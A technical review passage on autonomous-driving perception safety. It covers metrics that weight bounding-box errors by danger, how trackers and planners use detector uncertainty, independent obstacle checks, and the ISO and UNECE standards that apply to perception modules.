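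The task also covered only one kind of hazard, at parking speed, and didn't penalize unnecessary braking, so the experiment couldn't reveal the weakness for oversized boxes. The combined score probably did best because it covers both kinds of failure that occurred. In most simulations the detector found the pedestrian, and the position of the box mattered. In others it missed the pedestrian, which affects NDS but not mAUSC.

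### Giving more weight to the near side

Once a box satisfies the constraints, its USC score can't improve, so USC doesn't distinguish a good box from a needlessly large one. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *EC-IoU*, proposed a graded alternative called ego-centric IoU. It gives each point of the true box on the ground a weight of

w = (distance to the centre of the true box / distance to the point)^α,

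where α controls how much the near side counts. The centre has a weight of 1, nearer points have more and farther points less. The score is then

EC-IoU = W(P ∩ G) / [W(G) + area(P) − area(P ∩ G)],

where W is the weighted area. If α is 0, this is the ordinary IoU.

If the 10-metre truck occupies the road from 20 to 30 metres ahead, a box one metre too near or too far has an IoU of 0.82. With α = 2, the EC-IoU is 0.85 for the nearer box and 0.78 for the farther one. With α = 4, the values are 0.88 and 0.74.

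Unlike USC, EC-IoU reaches 1 only if the two boxes match exactly, because any predicted area outside the true box increases the denominator. For distant objects the weights approach 1 everywhere, so the score approaches the IoU. The weighted area has no simple formula, so the software approximates it by multiplying the ordinary area by the geometric mean of the weights at the corners, which adds almost no computing time.

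The paper also gives a proof that, for boxes of equal size and IoU, a higher EC-IoU means the covered part is closer to the vehicle on average, but the last step doesn't hold in general. A narrow strip along the whole truck can have a higher weighted area than a compact patch near the middle, even if the patch is slightly closer on average, because the nearest end of the strip is weighted so heavily. The measure still ranks most pairs of boxes as intended, but a high score doesn't guarantee that the side facing the vehicle is covered.

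On nuScenes, the new score, EC-IoU, revealed a problem with trucks. CenterPoint's matched boxes had an average IoU of 0.76 for cars and 0.75 for trucks, but their average EC-IoU was 0.74 for cars and only 0.67 for trucks. The gap between the two scores for trucks was even larger for the other three detectors. PGD, for example, had an IoU of 0.71 and an EC-IoU of 0.53. Liao and colleagues suggest that trucks are hard to cover from the ego vehicle's angle because they are large, and recommend enlarging the boxes of such a class.

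### Training with the scores

A measure of safe coverage can also be part of the training loss. The USC paper uses 1 − IoGT, calculated in 3D. This loss is zero for any box that contains the object, however large, so Liao and colleagues gave it a weight of 20% and gave an ordinary accuracy loss the other 80%. Fine-tuning PGD with this mixture raised mAUSC from 75.4% to 78.5% and hardly changed NDS. Fine-tuning with the accuracy loss alone raised mAUSC only to 75.7%. But with the mixture, the scores for pedestrians, cars and trucks each improved by less than half a percentage point, so most of the gain in mAUSC must have come from other classes.

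The EC-IoU loss is 1 − EC-IoU. It needs no such balancing because the score already penalises oversized boxes. In the 2024 experiment on KITTI, Liao and colleagues fine-tuned PGD with either this loss or an ordinary IoU loss, then calculated average precision with EC-IoU as the matching criterion.

| PGD on KITTI | Cars (%) | Pedestrians (%) | Mean over classes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 14.48 | 5.59 | 7.23 |
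| Ordinary IoU loss | 17.95 | 4.45 | 9.36 |
| EC-IoU loss | 18.45 | 5.26 | 10.07 |

For cars, most of the improvement came from fine-tuning with any overlap loss, and the weighting added half a point. Results for pedestrians got worse. Liao and colleagues suspect this is because pedestrians are small and the dataset has only 4,487 of them, compared with 28,742 cars. They report the best of ten runs, which tends to overstate a method's effect.

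The 2026 experiments on nuScenes are more reliable because they average three runs. With α = 4, fine-tuning raised NDS-USC from 64.2% to 65.4% for PGD and from 64.1% to 64.8% for PETR, another camera detector. Both detectors produced safer boxes, and their standard accuracy also improved slightly.

### Fewer collisions in recorded scenes

Better scores matter only if the vehicle drives more safely, so Liao and colleagues tested the EC-IoU loss in SparseDrive, the end-to-end model described earlier. They added it to the detection part, left the other losses unchanged, and averaged the results over ten training runs.

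| Training loss for boxes | NDS (%) | EC-IoU (%) | Planned collisions (%) | Distance from the human path (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.43 | 42.46 | 0.111 | 0.59 |
| With EC-IoU, α = 2 | 51.68 | 43.15 | 0.086 | 0.60 |
| With EC-IoU, α = 4 | 51.46 | 43.25 | 0.078 | 0.60 |

The collision rate fell by 30%, although the standard detection score (NDS) got worse, so a developer who selected models by NDS would have rejected the model with the fewest collisions.

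SparseDrive's planner offers a plausible explanation. The model proposes several paths for the vehicle, predicts the movements of other road users, and sets the score of any path that would hit one of them to zero (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2024). If boxes lie closer to the vehicle, the model will reject more of the paths that pass too near an object. Liao and colleagues credit the joint training of detector and planner, but their experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

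The test was open-loop, which makes the result weaker than it sounds. The model plans a path for each recorded moment in nuScenes, and the evaluator checks whether that path would hit anything in the recording. The vehicle never follows the plan, so the test can't show whether it would correct a bad plan, what problems following the plan would cause, or how other road users would react. *EgoFSD* (2024) classifies the nuScenes collision rate as an open-loop measure for this reason. Both *EgoFSD* and *SparseWorld* (2026), which builds on SparseDrive, run closed-loop tests on a separate simulator benchmark, Bench2Drive.

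The absolute numbers are also small. The nuScenes validation set has about 6,000 labelled frames. If each produces one plan, the number of colliding plans per test fell from roughly seven to five. Liao and colleagues don't report how much the rate varied between training runs. For comparison, Sun and colleagues reported a rate of 0.06% for a larger version of SparseDrive that used images with four times as many pixels and didn't use the new loss.

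### Boxes from roadside sensors

In future, some vehicles may receive data from roadside cameras and lidars, which can detect objects hidden from the vehicle. Liao and colleagues tested such a cooperative detector on recordings from an intersection in Garching, near Munich. They counted only objects at least partly visible to the ego vehicle's camera, and matched boxes first by IoU and then by EC-IoU.

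| Sensors | Source of data | mAP with IoU (%) | mAP with EC-IoU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar | Vehicle only | 56.98 | 55.09 |
| Lidar | Vehicle and roadside | 67.49 | 55.76 |
| Camera | Vehicle only | 28.56 | 30.98 |
| Camera | Vehicle and roadside | 54.11 | 43.33 |
| Both | Vehicle only | 61.92 | 60.94 |
| Both | Vehicle and roadside | 71.11 | 68.44 |

With lidar alone, roadside data improved the ordinary score by 10.5 points but the EC-IoU score by only 0.7 points. The cooperative detector found more real objects and reported fewer false ones, but it tended to place boxes slightly too far from the vehicle. A car counts as detected only if its box scores at least 0.7, so even a small shift can push many boxes below the threshold. With cameras and lidar combined, most of the benefit remained.

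Liao and colleagues then estimated that cooperation would reduce collisions at an intersection from 5.48 to 2.67 per year. They acknowledge that this estimate rests on strong assumptions, but one of these undermines it. They converted points of mAP into collisions using the random variation in collision counts from year to year. That variation would exist even if every vehicle had the same detector, so it can't be used to estimate how much a better detector would help.

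### What other metrics count as dangerous

Researchers at Waymo proposed support distance error, which measures the gap between the vehicle and the object. Liao and colleagues describe it as comparing the edges of the predicted and true shapes along and across the vehicle's path. An error in metres is easy to relate to a planner's buffer, but the method was designed for lidar data. Waymo also proposed a nearly opposite metric, which tolerates camera detectors' errors along the line of sight.

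A planner-based comparison runs a planner twice, once with the predicted objects and once with the true ones, and measures how much the planned paths differ. An error that doesn't affect the plan doesn't add to this difference. However, a large difference isn't necessarily dangerous. If a box is too near and the planner stops early, the plan changes just as it would for a more serious error.

Object criticality asks which objects matter most. Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2023), in *Evaluating Object (Mis)Detection From a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, give each object three values between 0 and 1. They depend on its distance now, how close it will pass if nobody changes speed or direction, and how soon. Each value has the form 1 − (x/maximum)², and the combined weight is

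κ = 1 − (1 − κ_distance)(1 − κ_passing)(1 − κ_time).

Recall and precision are then calculated by summing these weights instead of counting objects. The researchers ranked nine detectors on nuScenes cars using 1,500 combinations of the three maximum values. The ranking differed from the usual one in 1,425 of the combinations when a match could be up to 4 metres off, and in 567 when it could be up to half a metre off.

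The combined weight is high for many objects that are not dangerous. With maxima of 30 metres for current distance, 20 metres for passing distance and 8 seconds for time, a car 15 metres away that will pass at a distance of 10 metres in 4 seconds gets a weight of 0.98, while a car on a collision course gets 1. The recall formula also uses the predicted weights of detected objects in its numerator, so a detector can make up for missing one object by overestimating the danger of another.

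*A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2025; first presented in 2020) instead defines zones in which a miss could lead to a collision. Its software predicts where the ego vehicle and each object will be during the time needed to brake, plus 10%. If an undetected object comes closer than a minimum safe distance, the software estimates the impact speed and multiplies the frame's score by a factor that is 0.9 for a harmless bump and 0 for a probable death. In one KITTI scene, a detector had 100% precision and 56% recall, but its safety score was 0 because it had missed a cyclist.

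This metric also rates how well predicted boxes cover nearby objects, using the share of the true box that is covered. The formula is meant to penalize oversized boxes when this share exceeds 1, which it never can. Oversized boxes therefore lose points only through the score's other component, the ordinary IoU.

*Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (Tanaka, Minoda and colleagues, 2025) includes the planner's buffer in its planning-aware average precision. A box whose nearest surface is more than half a metre too far away doesn't count as a match. For other boxes, the metric uses the average distance between predicted and true corners, so errors in size and heading also count. It excludes hidden objects, on the grounds that they rarely affect the plan. On nuScenes, the metric reversed the order of three well-known detectors. BEVFusion had the highest mAP (68.4%) and CenterPoint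 the lowest (56.3%), but CenterPoint led on the new metric, with 36.9% against BEVFusion's 26.0%.

Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, measure how hard the vehicle would have to brake or steer. For an object at distance R, a closing speed v and a reaction time t, the necessary braking is

a = v² / [2(R − v · t)].

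If a detector falsely reports a stationary object 25 metres ahead, a vehicle travelling at 8 m/s with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds would brake at 1.4 m/s². The metric adds up the unnecessary braking that false objects cause over time. For missed objects, it uses the hardest braking the miss could have required, allowing for the object's acceleration. On nuScenes cars, BEVFusion caused less than a tenth as much unnecessary braking as an older system, but its missed objects required about 30% more braking in total.

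Between 65% and 93% of the errors were below the researchers' thresholds for critical errors. Many of the rest were probably harmless too. About 90% of the missed cars rated critical on nuScenes were outside the ego vehicle's path, typically by more than 20 metres. They were rated critical because the software considered every physically possible collision and ignored lanes.

The table applies several of these metrics to the truck from the earlier example, 10 metres long and 20 metres ahead.

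| Metric | Box 1 m too far | Box 1 m too near |
|---|---|---|
| IoU | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| USC | 0.86 | 1 |
| EC-IoU (α = 2) | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Object criticality | Match at 2 and 4 m | Match at 2 and 4 m |
| Collision-relevant zones | Detected, 90% covered | Detected, 90% covered |
| Planning-aware precision | No match | Match at looser thresholds |
| Avoidance effort | No error | No error |

Object criticality, the collision-relevant zones and avoidance effort mainly assess which objects a detector misses or falsely reports. Their scores would barely change if a detector found every truck but placed each one a metre too far away. USC and EC-IoU assess localization, but they treat a parked car in a side street like one directly ahead at the same distance. A developer could combine the two kinds of measure, for example by weighting each object's USC score by its criticality.

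### Scoring a detector without its planner

Most of these metrics don't require a planner, so developers can compare detectors on the same recordings before the rest of the driving software exists, and the scores stay comparable when the planner changes. There is also some evidence that such scores predict collisions well. Liao and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which NDS tracked collision rates better than the planner-based comparison did.

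The main objection is that the harm from an error depends on the planner and the scene. If a box leaves 40 centimetres of a truck's rear uncovered, a half-metre buffer prevents contact and a 20-centimetre one doesn't, but USC gives the box the same score in both cases. Metrics computed without a planner still depend on assumptions about one. Planning-aware precision assumes a half-metre buffer, and USC assumes the vehicle won't drive around to the far side of an object.

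Tanaka and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on this question. They gave a planner perfect boxes in the closed-loop simulator nuPlan and then moved the boxes by 60 centimetres. The driving score runs from 0 to 1.

| Change to the boxes | mAP (%) | Planning-aware precision (%) | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.928 |
| Objects within 20 m moved nearer | 83.2 | 76.6 | 0.935 |
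| Objects within 20 m moved farther away | 83.3 | 24.7 | 0.858 |
| Objects beyond 20 m moved nearer | 77.3 | 79.2 | 0.931 |
| Objects beyond 20 m moved farther away | 77.3 | 25.0 | 0.925 |

The results confirm that direction matters, since moving nearby objects farther away made the driving clearly worse and moving them nearer did no harm, although mAP was the same in both cases. Planning-aware precision fell to about 25% whether the misplaced objects were near or distant, while the driving score fell by 0.070 for near objects and only 0.003 for distant ones. The metric therefore did not reflect this difference, although Tanaka and colleagues say that it does so well. The low precision values were also almost guaranteed, because the objects were moved 60 centimetres, just above the metric's limit of 50.

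Heading errors affected this planner at least as much as distance errors. Turning every box by 7.5 degrees reduced the driving score to 0.854, slightly below the score when nearby objects were moved 60 centimetres farther away. Turning the boxes by 15 degrees reduced it to 0.798. A metric based only on the nearest point of each box would miss much of this effect.

Metrics that don't use a planner are therefore useful for comparing detectors and finding recordings to examine more closely, which is how Kaul and colleagues recommend using theirs. These metrics can't establish how good a detector has to be, and Liao and colleagues left open what USC score would be sufficient for use on the road. A manufacturer could find a limit for its own vehicle by repeating Tanaka and colleagues' experiment with its own planner, moving and turning the boxes in small steps until the simulated vehicle starts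 to hit objects.

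## How tracking and planning use spatial uncertainty

A vehicle can drive safely with an imprecise bounding box if its software also has a good estimate of the error. The tracker uses the detector's estimated variance to weight each new detection, and the planner uses it to set the distance the vehicle keeps from the object. If the variance is understated, the track follows bad detections and the planner leaves too little room around the object.

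### How far a new detection moves the track

Many trackers combine frames with a Kalman filter, which keeps an estimate x and a variance P for each quantity, such as the position of a truck's rear end. Between frames, the filter moves the estimate forward at the object's estimated velocity and increases P, because the object may have braked or turned. A new detection z with variance R then moves the track by a share K of the difference:

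K = P / (P + R), x_new = x + K(z − x), P_new = (1 − K)P.

Suppose the track correctly places the rear of a stationary truck at 20 metres, with a σ of 0.3 metres. The next detection is a metre too far away, at 21 metres, and the true σ of the detector's errors is 0.6 metres. If the detector reports this σ, K is 0.09/0.45, or 0.2, and the track moves to 20.2 metres. If it reports a σ of 0.1 metres, K is 0.9 and the track moves to 20.9 metres.

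The filter with the understated σ calculates a σ of only 9 centimetres for the track, when the real value is √(0.1² · 0.3² + 0.9² · 0.6²), or 54 centimetres. The track also recovers slowly. If the next detection is exactly right and again has a stated σ of 0.1 metres, it moves the track back only to about 20.5 metres. Some trackers would reject this correct detection, because it lies more than six standard deviations from the prediction.

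Developers have often used one fixed measurement noise covariance, R, for all detections. *Probabilistic 3D Multi-Object Tracking for Autonomous Driving* (2020) calculates R from the detector's errors on training data, counting only boxes within 2 metres of the true one. A fixed R gives a half-hidden car the same weight as one in full view. *UTrack* (2024) instead uses the uncertainty of each detection. *Uncertainty estimation of the bounding box centroid for autonomous driving* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2022) estimates the uncertainty of box centres for the same purpose.

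Osterburg, Schütte and Bertram (2026), in *CANMOT*, tested whether the variances such filters report match their actual errors. They tracked CenterPoint's detections on nuScenes and measured squared errors relative to the reported variances across nine quantities covering position, size, horizontal velocity and heading. If the variances are correct, the total should average 9. Their most consistent filter, which set the measurement noise R from the detector's actual errors for each class, averaged 20.4, so its errors were typically about 1.5 times as large as reported. Errors exceeded the 95% limit in 20% of cases for cars and 45% for buses, instead of the expected 5%.

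When Osterburg and colleagues tuned all the variances for tracking accuracy, the accuracy score rose from 73.5% to 73.8%, but the average rose from 20.4 to 2,092. Errors were then about 15 times as large as stated. A developer who chose the filter with the better score would give the planner almost useless variances. The results may be optimistic because the researchers tuned and tested the filters on the same data.

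### Errors that repeat in every frame

A Kalman filter treats the errors of successive detections as independent, so 25 detections of the stationary truck, each with a σ of 0.5 metres, bring the filter's σ down to about 0.1 metres. But consecutive frames tend to share their errors. If any two errors have a correlation of r, the variance of the average of n detections is

σ² · [r + (1 − r)/n].

With a correlation of 0.5, the real σ after 25 frames is 0.36 metres, and a thousand frames would reduce it only to 0.35 metres.

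Averaging over more frames doesn't reduce a constant bias. Suppose a detector places the rear of every tanker 40 centimetres too far away. After 25 frames, the random part of the error has mostly averaged out, but the track still places the rear 40 centimetres too far away, while the filter's standard deviation is only 10 centimetres. Further frames lower the standard deviation without correcting the position. If testers have measured the bias on vehicles of known size, the developer can correct it. If they know only its typical size, the developer can add its square to the track's variance, which raises the standard deviation to 41 centimetres.

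### Enlarging obstacles by a multiple of σ

The simplest way to use σ in planning is to move each edge of the box outwards by kσ. With σ = 0.3 metres and k = 1.96, the margin is 0.59 metres, and if the error is Gaussian, there is a 2.5% chance that the real edge lies beyond it. If the real σ is 1.5 times as large, or 0.45 metres, the chance rises to about 9.6% with the same margin. Osterburg and colleagues' most consistent filter understated its errors by the same factor.

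Stricter margins are more sensitive to an understated σ. If the detector reports a σ of 0.3 metres, a 3σ margin of 0.9 metres should leave a 0.13% chance that the object extends past it. If the real σ is 0.45 metres, the chance is 2.3%, about 17 times as high.

### Limiting the probability of a collision

A chance constraint requires the planner to choose a path whose probability of collision stays below a limit δ. For a vehicle stopping behind a single edge whose position error is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, this is the same as keeping a margin of a fixed number of σ. If δ is 1%, the bumper must stop at least 2.33σ before the estimated edge, which is 0.70 metres when σ is 0.3 metres.

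Risk can accumulate along a path. A planner that checks 50 future moments and allows a 1% risk at each could accept a total risk of as much as 50%. Keeping the total to 1% by dividing it equally among the moments allows 0.02% at each and raises the margin to 3.54σ, or 1.06 metres. This is usually too cautious, because a box that is wrong at one moment tends to be wrong in the same way at the next, so the risks overlap.

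Representing vehicles as simple shapes can also make collision estimates more cautious. *Interpretable Collision Avoidance and Feasibility Guarantees through an Uncertainty Aware Pipeline* (2026) calculates collision probabilities using circles that enclose each vehicle at any heading, so the result is never below the true risk. For a car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide, the circle has a radius of 2.4 metres. When two such cars are side by side in lanes 3.5 metres wide, their circles overlap even though the cars are 1.7 metres apart. The method also treats vehicle lengths and widths as known, so it does not account for uncertainty about them.

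*U-OBCA* (2026) uses polygons, which fit vehicles more closely, and covers a range of possible error distributions instead of assuming one. In a real parking test, the vehicle passed within 17 centimetres of an obstacle. Each calculation took 400 milliseconds on average, which may be acceptable for parking but is too slow for ordinary traffic.

All these methods depend on the variances they receive. *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (2026) therefore applies proper scoring rules to the predicted collision risks while the planner controls the vehicle, which would reveal a planner that predicts a 1% risk but collides in 5% of cases. Some evidence suggests that passing uncertainty on to the planner helps. *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2026) compared two planning systems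 in closed-loop simulation, and the one that used the upstream uncertainty coped better with complex scenes. The study concerned uncertainty about an object's class, so it is only indirect evidence that passing on uncertainty about its box would help.

### Uncertainty in a safe following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of formal rules for when a vehicle has to brake or give way. Its minimum following distance, as *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) presents it, is

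d = v_r · ρ + ½ · a · ρ² + (v_r + ρ · a)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2b_f).

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front vehicles, ρ is the response time, and a is the rear vehicle's highest acceleration during that time. The rear vehicle then brakes at no less than b, and the front vehicle at no more than b_f. If both drive at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 5 m/s² and b_f = 8 m/s², the distance is about 29 metres.

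Spatial uncertainty affects both the measured gap and d. The planner measures the gap from the box, so it should subtract a margin for uncertainty in the box's edge, such as 0.59 metres, before comparing the gap with d. The tracker estimates v_f, which d depends on, from successive boxes. If the front vehicle is really travelling at 19 m/s, d rises by 2.4 metres, about four times the edge margin.

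Using the worst case for every term would make the distance impractical. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) notes that a distance long enough for an icy hill would be so excessive on dry, flat roads that few people would want to use the vehicle. The paper also avoids putting probability distributions into the formula. Instead, it divides driving conditions into small regions with strict limits and proves a safe distance for each. The remaining uncertainty is whether the vehicle has chosen the right region. This approach works for road friction and slope, but box errors vary between objects within the same region.

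### Extra computation where it could change the plan

In October 2026, Chen and colleagues used their Gaussian box detector in a system called SIGMA, which combines σ-based margins with selective use of a large cloud model. Its planner enlarges each box by a radius that should exceed both horizontal position errors with a chosen probability. If σ is 0.3 metres in both directions and the probability is 95%, the radius is 0.67 metres.

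The radius depends only on the uncertainty of the box's centre, although the detector also predicts a σ for length and width. For the truck seen from behind, whose length had a σ of 1 metre and whose centre had a σ of 0.5 metres, the 95% radius would be about 0.98 metres. The hidden front end would have a 16% chance of lying beyond the enlarged box.

The onboard detector flags an object as possibly unknown if its confidence is below 0.8. To find out whether more information would help, the system samples plausible positions of the objects and plans a path for each sample. It then calculates the expected planning gain, the average of

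(J_cautious − J_sampled) / J_cautious,

where J is the planner's cost for leaving the intended path and for strong or abrupt control movements. If the enlarged boxes give a cost of 100 and three samples give 100, 90 and 50, the gain is 20%. The vehicle contacts the cloud only if the gain outweighs the costs of computation and delay, and if the reply should arrive before the vehicle reaches the obstacle. The cloud model identifies the objects and recommends keeping the lane or changing it. The onboard planner still controls the vehicle.

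This can save computation, but the gain doesn't measure danger. If the detector places a truck a metre too far away with a σ of 10 centimetres, every sample leads to almost the same plan, so the gain is close to zero and the vehicle doesn't send a request for help. A sample in which the truck sticks out further than expected can even lower the gain, because it makes the plan score worse.

In the CARLA simulator, Chen and colleagues compared SIGMA with a vehicle that never used the cloud and one that used it every 5 seconds. The table shows how long each took to finish the route.

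| Test | No cloud (s) | Fixed intervals (s) | SIGMA (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary obstacles, 6 m/s | 25.94 | 24.09 | 22.35 |
| Two unknown objects, 3 m/s | 55.36 | 47.60 | 45.44 |
| Junction with a moving unknown vehicle | Always failed | 23.40 | 17.28 |

In the first test, SIGMA contacted the cloud twice instead of four times. In the slower tests, its success rate was close to 100%, more than 6% better than the next-best system. Chen and colleagues counted both crashes and getting stuck as failures and give no separate collision rate. They also report no measured cloud delay, although their decision rule depends on it. A vehicle moving at 6 m/s travels 12 metres during a 2-second wait for a reply.

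A more serious problem is that the driving results don't test σ-based margins. *Opportunistic Collaborative Planning with Large Vision Model Guided Control* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had already reported the same figures for an earlier version of the system, which based the margin on the detection confidence c, using 0.3 + 3(1 − c) metres. The 2026 paper tests σ itself only on KITTI, where boxes with a larger σ tended to be less accurate (a correlation of 0.41). That correlation doesn't show whether a 95% radius is large enough for 95% of objects.

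### What large margins cost

Suppose a vehicle 1.8 metres wide has to pass between two rows of parked cars 3.5 metres apart, which leaves 1.7 metres of free width. If the detector states a σ of 0.3 metres, the margins on both sides take up 1.18 metres, and the vehicle can pass. If the detector correctly states a σ of 0.45 metres, the margins take up 1.76 metres, and the vehicle cannot pass. A developer may then be tempted to lower the stated σ until the vehicle gets through, which would hide the risk without reducing it. At the CARLA junction, the vehicle without cloud access similarly failed because the margins around uncertain objects left its planner too few options.

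Sudden changes in σ can cause hard braking. Suppose a vehicle travelling at 5 m/s is braking at 3 m/s² to stop in 4.2 metres. If another car briefly hides the object ahead and its σ jumps from 0.3 to 1.3 metres, the margin grows by almost 2 metres. The vehicle would then need to brake at 5.7 m/s², even though the object hasn't moved. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) acknowledges a similar drawback in RSS, whose prescribed responses can be harsh on passengers.

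Lowering an uncertain object's confidence score avoids these problems but, as with Gaussian YOLOv3, may cause the software to discard the object. SIGMA multiplies the score by a learned factor between 0 and 1 that is lower when the box is uncertain. A score of 0.5 and a factor of 0.45 give 0.225, so software that discards boxes below 0.25 would remove the object and its margin. Under the 2025 rule for margins, an object with a confidence of 0.26 would get a margin of 2.5 metres, and one with 0.24 would get none.

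### Slower driving, more views and an independent check

Slowing down is the most general response to a large σ. At 6 m/s², a vehicle needs 16 metres to stop from 50 km/h but less than 6 metres from 30 km/h. Driving slower also gives the sensors more time to correct the box. *Dependable Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles Considering Perception Uncertainties* (Zhang, 2024) presents a decision model that accounts for uncertainty about a pedestrian's position. The model can lower the vehicle's maximum speed, alone or together with a larger buffer around obstacles. In simulations, it improved safety when pedestrians behaved unexpectedly.

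Views from new positions help if the uncertainty comes from a hidden part of an object. A vehicle waiting at a junction can move forward slowly until the front of a half-hidden truck comes into view. Further frames from the same position would add little. A cloud model that works with the vehicle's own images might recognise an unfamiliar object, but it can't measure an end that no sensor has recorded.

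Neither response helps when a box is wrong and its σ is small. An independent obstacle check can help, because it doesn't use the detector's box or its variance. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) builds one from a simple geometric algorithm that separates lidar points on obstacles from those on the ground. If the slope between neighbouring points changes by more than 10 degrees, the algorithm assigns the higher point to an obstacle. The researchers could therefore prove how tall an obstacle must be for the algorithm to detect it at a given distance. If the main system has missed an obstacle that the vehicle could hit, the check applies the brakes.

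The proof also gives a maximum safe speed,

v = √((a · L)² + 2 · a · D) − a · L,

where a is the braking rate, L is the computing delay and D is the distance available for stopping. In their simulation, a was 7.5 m/s², L was 0.01 seconds and D was about 21 metres, which gave a limit of 17.7 m/s (64 km/h). Below this speed, the vehicle avoided collisions as well as one that braked from the start. The guarantee covers only obstacles that are stationary or moving away. It also requires working sensors, and the researchers estimate that haze cuts the lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth.

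Researchers tested an obstacle-detection algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes from Waymo's public dataset. The algorithm had to detect obstacles without overestimating their distance by more than 10 centimetres plus 5%, and cover at least 75% of the side facing the vehicle. An automatic check found that it met these requirements for 7,402 of the 7,565 obstacles that posed a collision risk. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand, attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and 10 to the algorithm splitting one vehicle into several boxes, and concluded that it had missed no obstacles.

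These limits are too loose to catch every uncovered part. At 20 metres, they allow an overestimate of 1.1 metres, so a truck's box that is a metre too far away would pass. The distance limit tightens as the vehicle approaches, to 35 centimetres at 5 metres, but the 75% limit doesn't. If a trailer 2.5 metres wide sticks out half a metre beyond its box on the traffic side, the box still covers 80% of its rear, so it would pass. A check for uncovered parts would have to compare the lidar points with the planned path, not just test whether the main system has found the object.

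An independent check can also stop the vehicle unnecessarily. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) tested a vehicle whose main system missed an obstacle in the next lane. With the original check, the vehicle completed 10% of its runs, because it braked to a stop for an obstacle it would have passed. The newer check uses the main system's lane detection and, for an obstacle in a neighbouring lane, only releases the accelerator. With it, the vehicle completed 70% of its runs. When the obstacle was in the vehicle's own lane, the vehicle crashed in every run with the main system alone and stopped in every run with either check. Each configuration had only ten runs.

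In a separate simulation, the check passed the obstacle's location to the planner before braking, and the vehicle found a way around it in 29 of 39 runs. But the improvements make the check less independent of the main system. If the main system misses an obstacle and also misplaces the lane boundary, the newer check may only release the accelerator where the original would have braked.

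## What a safety case for a perception module must show

Before a driverless vehicle goes on the road, its manufacturer has to show that the vehicle's bounding boxes, margins and checks are good enough together. It usually does this in a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. The argument starts with a broad claim, such as that the vehicle hits pedestrians no more often than a stated rate. The manufacturer then divides this claim into narrower ones until tests or calculations can support each of them directly.

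Many engineers draw the safety argument as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, point out that some draw the tree only to document decisions they have already made, and that the notation gives little guidance on whether the evidence is good enough. A newer method, Assurance 2.0, adds "defeaters", counterarguments that the developer must refute or openly accept as remaining risk. For the claim that boxes cover pedestrians, an obvious defeater is that the labels in the test data fail to cover them.

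### Three standards and no limit on box errors

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems, such as a failed processor or a software bug. Engineers rate each hazard by its severity, how often the vehicle is exposed to it and how well a driver could control it. These ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level from A to D, with D the strictest. Hazards below A are rated QM ("quality management"), meaning ordinary quality processes are enough. A bounding box that misses the last metre of a truck can come from hardware and software that work as designed, so ISO 26262 hardly applies to it.

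ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which is the absence of unreasonable risk from performance limits rather than faults. Manufacturers have to look for triggering conditions, which are features of a scenario, such as heavy rain, that cause a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. They also set an acceptance criterion for the remaining risk of the whole vehicle and can use it to derive performance targets for parts such as the detector.

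A component can be rated not safety-critical under ISO 26262 but still be hazardous under ISO 21448. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan et al., 2026) gives an example from the chipmaker Qualcomm. Software mistakenly places a car on a motorway when it is on a nearby road, and offers the driver hands-off driving where the feature isn't meant to work. The hazard gets a QM rating under ISO 26262, but the same severity and controllability ratings require an assessment of the remaining risk under ISO 21448.

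ISO/PAS 8800 extends both standards to artificial intelligence. Developers derive safety requirements for the AI system, link each one to requirements for the data, and keep monitoring the system in operation. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (Patel and Jung, 2026) explains that if the system meets its requirements only for some inputs, developers have to report this to the team responsible for the surrounding system. For example, they would have to report that a detector meets its limit in dry weather but not in rain.

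None of the three sets a general limit on IoU or on how much of an object a box may leave uncovered. The right limit depends on the vehicle's speed, where it drives and its planner's buffer, so each manufacturer has to derive and defend its own.

### The rules in December 2026

The current editions date from 2018 for ISO 26262, 2022 for ISO 21448 and 2024 for ISO/PAS 8800. A third edition of ISO 26262 is still a working draft. Its comment period closed in March 2026, according to a project entry from the Serbian standards institute ISS. The draft of Part 7 still excludes nominal performance, according to ISO, so it would not cover how well a fault-free detector draws its boxes. In February, ISO (2026) registered proposals for two new parts of ISO/PAS 8800, one on definitions and concepts and one on general requirements.

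On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules take effect in January 2027 (The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026)). They consist of a Global Technical Regulation, which each country implements through its own rules, and UN Regulation 185, on the approval of vehicles with automated driving systems. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists Regulation 185 as adopted at the same session.

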